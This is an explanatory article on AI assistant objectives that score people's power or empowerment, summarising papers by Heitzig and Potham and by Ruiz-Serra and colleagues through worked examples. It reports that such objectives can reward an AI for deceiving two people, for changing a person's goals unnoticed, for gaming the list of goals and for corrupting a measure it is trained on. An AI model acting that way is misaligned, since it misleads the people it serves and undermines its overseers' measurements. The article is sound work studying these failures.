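| Takes room 1 whatever he wants | 3.17 | 1 | 0.71 |

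Locking Bob out would raise Alice's power by 0.30 bits but cost him more than 2, so the total falls sharply.

The last row shows an advantage over summed empowerment, which rewarded the assistant for persuading Bob to keep to room 1. Capability depends on what the robot predicts Bob will do when he wants something. If he takes room 1 even when he wants room 5, he has lost seven goals, so the measure penalizes this kind of scripting. But if the assistant changed what Bob wants, so that he now prefers room 1, neither person's score would change, because the robot averages over all his possible goals regardless of which one he holds.

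When Bob is locked out, he controls nothing but still scores 1 bit, because the starting state and the inevitable ending each count as an attained goal. Scores in this system can therefore include goals that come true without the person acting, so anyone looking for loss of control should compare scores rather than read one alone.

### Fair shares and social norms

Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot with this objective would divide resources fairly. Suppose it can split a fixed amount of a resource between two people, and m units give a person f(m) bits of power. The robot then prefers an equal split if f is linear, concave or only mildly convex, that is, unless each further unit adds much more power than the one before.

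The 2025 paper gives examples on both sides of that line. With M = 1 and f(m) = m², the robot gives everything to one person. Adding 0.1 log m to f makes having nothing disastrous, and the robot then gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other. Control over a single lamp is also close to the line, because the reliability exponent favours giving one person full control while the aversion to inequality favours sharing. Whether the random device wins depends on their relative strength.

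The earlier paper supports equal splits of money with a model of a world that has many yes-or-no features. Each feature is controlled by an agent who sets it by tossing a coin, unless someone pays that agent one unit to make a particular choice. Two people who receive equal amounts can buy the same number of choices, and the paper proves that the equal split is best. But the recipients gain power by making other agents' choices predictable, and the total includes only the recipients' power. If the paid agents were people with goals of their own, the robot would have to count their losses or gains too before anyone could call the result fair.

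The total also does not reflect whether the same person always has more power, because it combines people's power at each moment before combining moments. If Alice has 1.58 bits and Bob 0.58 on every day of the week, the long-term score is the same as if they swapped those scores daily. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first computes each person's lifetime power and then combines people. With a large enough ξ, this alternative would favour swapping.

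The 2026 paper bases its argument about norms on people's expectations. Where people drive on the right, the robot's model predicts that most drivers will expect others to keep right and will therefore keep right themselves. Driving on the left would cause collisions and so reduce people's power, so the robot drives on the right. If it meets a single driver, committing to either side works equally well unless the driver has a habit, and a habit of driving on the right makes the right side the better choice. The paper presents its claims about norms and resource splits without formal analysis.

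This gives the robot a reason to follow a norm that makes people predictable to each other, whether or not the norm is fair. A household custom that Bob leaves the lamp to Alice raises the total from −0.42 to 0, as the lock does. A custom that served both people better would score higher, but the robot may have no way to introduce one.

The objective can also reward deception. In one of the 2025 examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by doing the opposite of the other. If both correctly predict the other's choice, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total rises from −3.32 to −1.83 bits, so the objective favours misleading them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding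 a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs and the robot's own model of behaviour. They also remark that such effects may not be undesirable if they raise aggregate power, but people might reasonably object to being deceived to raise a score.

All these results depend on a model of behaviour and a list of possible goals, both of which someone has to supply. A designer can inflate a person's measured power by describing some of their goals in finer detail than others. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model and goal set, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. They also say they did not investigate how far one human can influence another's capability, which is the central question for bystanders.

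The only experiment, in the 2025 paper, had a single simulated human. A locked door separated the human from part of a small grid, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. The parameters included ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is evidence that the objective can produce useful help without knowledge of the person's actual goal, but an experiment with one human can't test trade-offs between people.

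### A chain from attained goals to capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the individual power score, without summing over people, and relate it to empowerment through a third quantity, which they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal G that a person is pursuing and the resulting sequence of states ξ (here ξ is not the inequality parameter). It measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.

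They prove that

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s).

The right-hand term is closed-loop empowerment, the capacity. The term to its left is the directed information that the person's actual behaviour generates. Revelation cannot exceed this directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

The floor B comes from power. Suppose a person has N equally likely goals, no two of which the same sequence of states can satisfy. An observer can guess the goal by checking which one came true. If the person usually attains their goal, the guess is usually right. The chance of a wrong guess is at most

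P_e = 1 − 2^(I_h) / N,

and a standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum amount of information:

B = log₂ N − h(P_e) − P_e log₂(N − 1),

where h is the binary entropy. If P_e exceeds (N − 1)/N, the error rate of a random guess, B is 0.

In the lamp example, all four quantities can coincide. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave out goals that are met at the start, so Alice has two, "on" and "off". If Bob flips one time in ten, she attains either goal nine times in ten. With ζ = 1, which the paper allows, P_e is 0.1 and the floor is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, the same as her capacity, so all of her capacity helps her get the lamp into the state she wants.

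### Nine bits of useless control

The chain guarantees nothing in the other direction. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person in a hub wants to enter one of four rooms and has three time steps. The robot can enable either of two interfaces. One is a board of seven toggles that is irrelevant to all of the person's goals, and the doors stay shut while it is enabled. The other opens the doors and freezes the toggles.

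With the board, the person can flip one of seven toggles or wait at each step. That gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment, but no goal is attainable. With the doors, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or keep waiting. That gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits, and every goal is attainable for certain. A robot that maximizes empowerment chooses the board. Adding toggles or time steps can make the board's empowerment exceed the doors' by any amount.

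The example casts doubt on the gains from restricting other people. Suppose Bob is also at the board and randomly resets every toggle at each step. Alice's capacity through the board is then 0. Removing Bob raises it to 9 bits but brings her no closer to a room. Before accepting a gain in bits as a reason to restrict someone, a scorer should check which of the user's goals became more attainable. In the staircase lamp example, the gain was real because Alice went from an even chance of having light to being certain of having it.

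Scoring goals instead of bits solves the problem only if the list of goals leaves out the toggles. To avoid arbitrary lists, Heitzig and Potham consider treating every state as a possible goal. On the board, a person can reach 64 toggle settings within three steps, including the initial one, so their power would be 6 bits with perfect play and a discount close to 1. With the doors, they can reach only five states, the hub and the four rooms, which gives 2.32 bits, so the robot would again choose the board. Choosing a useful list therefore takes some judgement about what people care about, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot maximizing attainment can game the choice of list.

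Revelation fails as a substitute for attainment in a different way. In another of their examples, a person with two goals attains whichever one they pursue 90% of the time, and revelation is 0.9 bits. The researchers then swap the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces the other's outcome. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. The same happens to a diner whose waiter always brings the dish listed after the one ordered, at least until the diner notices and adjusts.

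These failures come from worlds built to produce them, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had 50 states, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, so there was no useless control, and nothing was swapped. Even so, capacity and revelation agreed on the best state in only 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor in 41.8%. On average, the states had 0.585 bits of capacity, 0.497 of revelation and 0.274 of guaranteed revelation. The measures tended to rise and fall together, but a robot choosing the best state would often pick a different state depending on the measure it used.

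For systems already in use, the paper offers a floor that an operator can estimate from records. It needs the fraction p of occasions on which a person attained the goal they were pursuing, and the average number K of the N listed goals that came true, wanted or not. If the goals are equally likely, revelation is at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)), with q = K/N.

If Alice gets the lamp she wants nine times in ten, p is 0.9, q is 0.5 and the floor is 0.53 bits. The floor is the same if she gets it only one time in ten, so an operator must check that p is greater than q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the figure for monitoring but not for training, because a system rewarded for its own measurement would corrupt that measurement. They do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective.

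Their model contains one human and one robot, and they describe it as the base case for an extension to several people with private goals. An operator could already compute the monitoring floor separately for Alice and Bob, but the chain has no term for a bystander's losses, so it cannot be used to decide whether Alice's gain justifies Bob's loss.
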